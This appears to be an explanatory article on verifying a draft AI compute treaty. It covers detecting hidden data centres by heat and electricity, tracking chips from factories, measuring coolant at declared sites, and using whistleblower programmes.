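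Some other proposals set limits closer to what satellites can find. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight, including *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit clusters faster than 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is about 10,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. *Keep the Future Human* would prohibit clusters faster than 10²⁰, or about 100,000 H100s. But both would also regulate much smaller clusters, starting at about 100 H100s in *A Narrow Path* and 1,000 in *Keep the Future Human*.

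### How firm is the 10 MW figure?

The 10 MW figure rests on Clymer's classifier alone, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, so monitors with better images might find smaller sites.

Other estimates are based on judgement, and they differ. The treaty's drafters think intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be hard to find. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart were more pessimistic. They thought a search might work for data centres with more than 50,000 chips, but that a site with 5,000 H100s, drawing about 6 MW, would use too little power for its consumption to reveal it.

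Cooling towers are also becoming a less useful sign of an AI site, because many new sites don't have any. Stargate Abilene uses air-cooled chillers, and dry coolers are often enough for racks that accept warm coolant. A 10 MW site would still need five or six 2 MW chillers, which is a lot for a building of 2,000 square metres, but an analyst would have to notice the number of chillers as well as their type.

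Deliberate concealment makes all of this harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### More computing from the same heat

The figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent is already out of date. Nvidia lists Rubin at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second and the H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵. Each Rubin GPU therefore counts as about 8.8 H100s, but it uses only about three times as much power as one H100.

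| System | H100-equivalents | Power | Heat from 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H100s | 8 | 10.2 kW | 12.8 MW |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 180 | 120–130 kW | 6.7–7.2 MW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 640 | 190–230 kW | 3.0–3.6 MW |

Sixteen Vera Rubin racks therefore provide the 10,000 H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable, but give off only a third of the heat the pair assumed. One of the sites that Clymer's classifier missed had a capacity of 3.2 MW. Vera Rubin racks totalling 10 MW would hold about 28,000 to 34,000 H100-equivalents.

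Two Rubin GPUs would be enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit. With their share of the rack's other equipment, they give off about 6 kW of heat. A 10 MW site therefore gives off roughly 1,700 times as much heat as the smallest cluster the treaty would cover.

Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt grows by about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a fixed amount of computing gives off a tenth as much heat after five years. This is one reason the draft treaty would restrict research as well as chips. It would stop work on ways to train models outside monitored facilities. It would also stop work on more efficient AI chips, partly because a data centre that used them would be easier to hide. Stopping the chip research would also end progress that saves electricity and water. The drafters acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

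### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the chips instead. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory they use, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Inspectors at these few places could record each chip as it is made and follow it through packaging, sale and installation. Under the draft treaty, a factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

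Chip tracking works as well for 16 chips as for 16,000, because inspectors follow each chip individually. A small batch is easier to steal or divert than a large one, but Koopmanschap and Barten see no particular cluster size at which tracking stops working. A secret chip factory could eventually defeat tracking. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible for now, and any such factory would be larger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

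Once the chips are in a declared data centre, inspectors don't need to check every one. Suppose an owner has secretly removed 1% of the chips on its register. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

The sample has to be about 300 chips whether the site holds 10,000 or a million. Cameras and controls at the exits make it harder to move chips between visits.

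Factory tracking starts too late to cover the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership records, which link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million untraced.

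A million chips would be enough for 100 clusters of 10,000, or 62,500 clusters of 16. Most of them are probably in ordinary businesses with nothing to hide. But the treaty's drafters estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so a large part of the gap could be chips whose owners have good reason to conceal them. Even with a complete list of owners, investigators would still have to ask each company where it put its chips.

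The drafters argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. They are answering the objection that old chips hardly matter because new production will soon dwarf them. The drafters are right if a fixed amount of computing is dangerous, which is the assumption behind any compute threshold. If only the most advanced models are dangerous, old chips matter less each year.

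### Records of coolers and electricity

Data centres buy specialised equipment besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest using documents from the suppliers of that equipment to look for hidden sites. The draft treaty counts cooling equipment as AI hardware, and its drafters propose interviewing the technicians who install it.

Records of who buys indoor cooling equipment could reveal more than images of outdoor cooling equipment. A hospital and a small AI site may buy the same chiller, but a hospital has no use for a hundred cold plates shaped to fit Nvidia's GPUs. These records would be most useful for finding recent chips that need liquid cooling. They would miss older clusters that use air cooling, as many H100 servers do.

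Electricity records can also narrow the search, because a data centre's load is large and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, a short enough list to check. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW. Under the proposed treaty, inspectors would visit every aluminium smelter to check that it had not been converted into a data centre.

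At 1 MW the number of data centres is somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000, and at 100 kW millions of American businesses have similar loads. Combining electricity records with images helps, because a small building with a heavy, constant load is unusual even if its size and its load are each unremarkable. But utilities have to provide the records, so a foreign government can't count on getting them.

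### The register Europe already has

The European Union already requires reports from data centres far smaller than satellites can reliably find. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation, operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report to a European database every year, unless the site is used only for defence or civil protection.

A capacity of 500 kW, a twentieth of 10 MW, is enough for about 390 H100s in ordinary servers, or for two Vera Rubin racks with the computing power of nearly 1,300 H100s. The draft treaty's limit is still about 25 times lower than the computing power of those H100s, and 80 times lower than that of the Rubin racks.

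Operators report the site's name, owner, location and IT power, and how much energy and water it uses. They also report how much waste heat they reuse and at what temperature. These figures give the site's PUE and WUE, and an analyst with the figures for one site could compare its electricity use with its cooling. Operators are not required to report the number or type of AI chips.

The public sees much less. The European Commission publishes totals and averages for each country and for the EU, and keeps the site-level figures reported under the regulation confidential. The directive separately requires operators to publish some information themselves, but they can withhold business secrets.

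The 2024 regulation was the first phase of a planned rating scheme. The Commission intended to follow it in 2026 with a package of energy efficiency measures for data centres, including ratings. An efficiency rating would help customers compare sites, but an arms inspector could learn little from it about the computing done there.

The EU's rule shows that governments can demand data from sites as small as 500 kW without treating them as military secrets. The rule works because operators have little to gain by lying about their water use. A treaty limiting computing would give them a much stronger motive to lie, so inspectors would need a way to check the declarations.

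### Measuring the coolant

At a declared site, heat provides a check that doesn't depend on the electricity meters. An inspector can calculate the heat from the earlier coolant equation, using a flow meter and two thermometers, one where the coolant enters the hall and one where it leaves.

Suppose an operator declares 50 Vera Rubin racks, and the meters show that they use 9.5 MW. The inspector measures 280 kilograms of Nvidia's coolant a second, warming by 10 °C:

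280 × 3,950 × 10 = 11.1 MW.

Unless an instrument is faulty, the extra 1.6 MW must have come from electricity that the meters missed. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and use cooling equipment and heat to check the measured power. The coolant reading alone gives a minimum for the heat produced, because some heat always leaves the racks by air. The inspector should also average the reading over several hours, since a large coolant loop takes time to warm up or cool down.

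At a large site, a small measurement error can hide a lot of computing power. If the flow meter is accurate to 1.5% and each thermometer to 0.1 °C, the combined error is about 2%. At 100 MW that is 2 MW, enough to run nearly nine Vera Rubin racks, which together have around 350 times the computing power that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. An inspector could detect those racks more easily by counting the racks in the hall than by measuring the cooling.

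Inspectors also can't tell from the coolant what the chips computed. Baker and colleagues describe a method called compute accounting, which compares the work the chips could have done with the work the operator declares. In one version, sensors record each chip's power, and the inspector multiplies it by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy. That number changes with the type of calculation, how often the chip fetches data from memory, and the weather. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

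Another version starts from chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (top operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. If the result is well below the hours that the chips ran, the operator would have to explain the gap. But inspectors can only estimate the utilisation that a good engineer would reach. For 10,000 H100s running for 30 days, the difference between 40% and 45% comes to 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the amount in a banned training run. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors outside the chip suit agreements that can allow for a small share of undeclared computing, which the draft treaty could not do at a site of this size.

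Limiting the network is a more promising way to tell training from inference. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry the text users send and receive, but not the gradients that groups would need to exchange to train a large model together. The operator needs only slightly different network equipment, and inspectors don't have to see any code. Training methods that exchange data less often would weaken this control, so the limits might have to become stricter over time.

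### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which should eventually be able to expose a violation without the others:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power and other physical quantities
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

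The coolant measurement would support the sensors, and satellite images would only supplement the six layers.

The technical layers are not ready. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and owners can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices could go beside existing chips, but precise monitoring might need one for every chip, and each side would have to be sure the other hadn't built a spying tool into the devices.

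Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. Real colleagues influence each other, and a government could choose the most loyal staff, so the true chances may be much lower. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI could reduce the number of people a project needs.

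The proposals would make reporting as safe as possible. Employees would regularly visit an office secured by the inspecting side, so a whistleblower's visit would not stand out. The draft treaty would cancel any contract that forbade such reports and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Its drafters rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors at every size the treaty covers, down to 16 H100s. At that smallest size, they rate satellites and electricity records as having no value.

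The layers also protect each other. Anyone who wanted to deceive the sensors at a declared site would need engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's catalogue, Wasil and colleagues' proposal similarly combines satellites, aircraft and electricity data with factory inspections, a register of chip locations, financial intelligence and whistleblowers.

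But the methods for finding hidden sites are less independent than they look. A smaller site gives off less heat and needs less equipment and fewer staff, so images, supplier records and whistleblowers are all less likely to reveal it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification that will fail first as thresholds fall. They also found that the eight proposals cover this less than they cover controlling sites inspectors already know about. Two of the eight include no method for finding hidden sites.

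If factory tracking worked perfectly, the search would be needed only for chips made before the agreement. Those chips typically last a few years, but the problem might not shrink as they fail, because better algorithms would make the remaining chips more useful. Suppose half of the hidden chips fail every two years, while the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, the remaining half could do 4.5 times as much as the full stock could at the start. The treaty would ban research on such algorithms for this reason, but satellites and flow meters could not be used to check whether researchers were complying.
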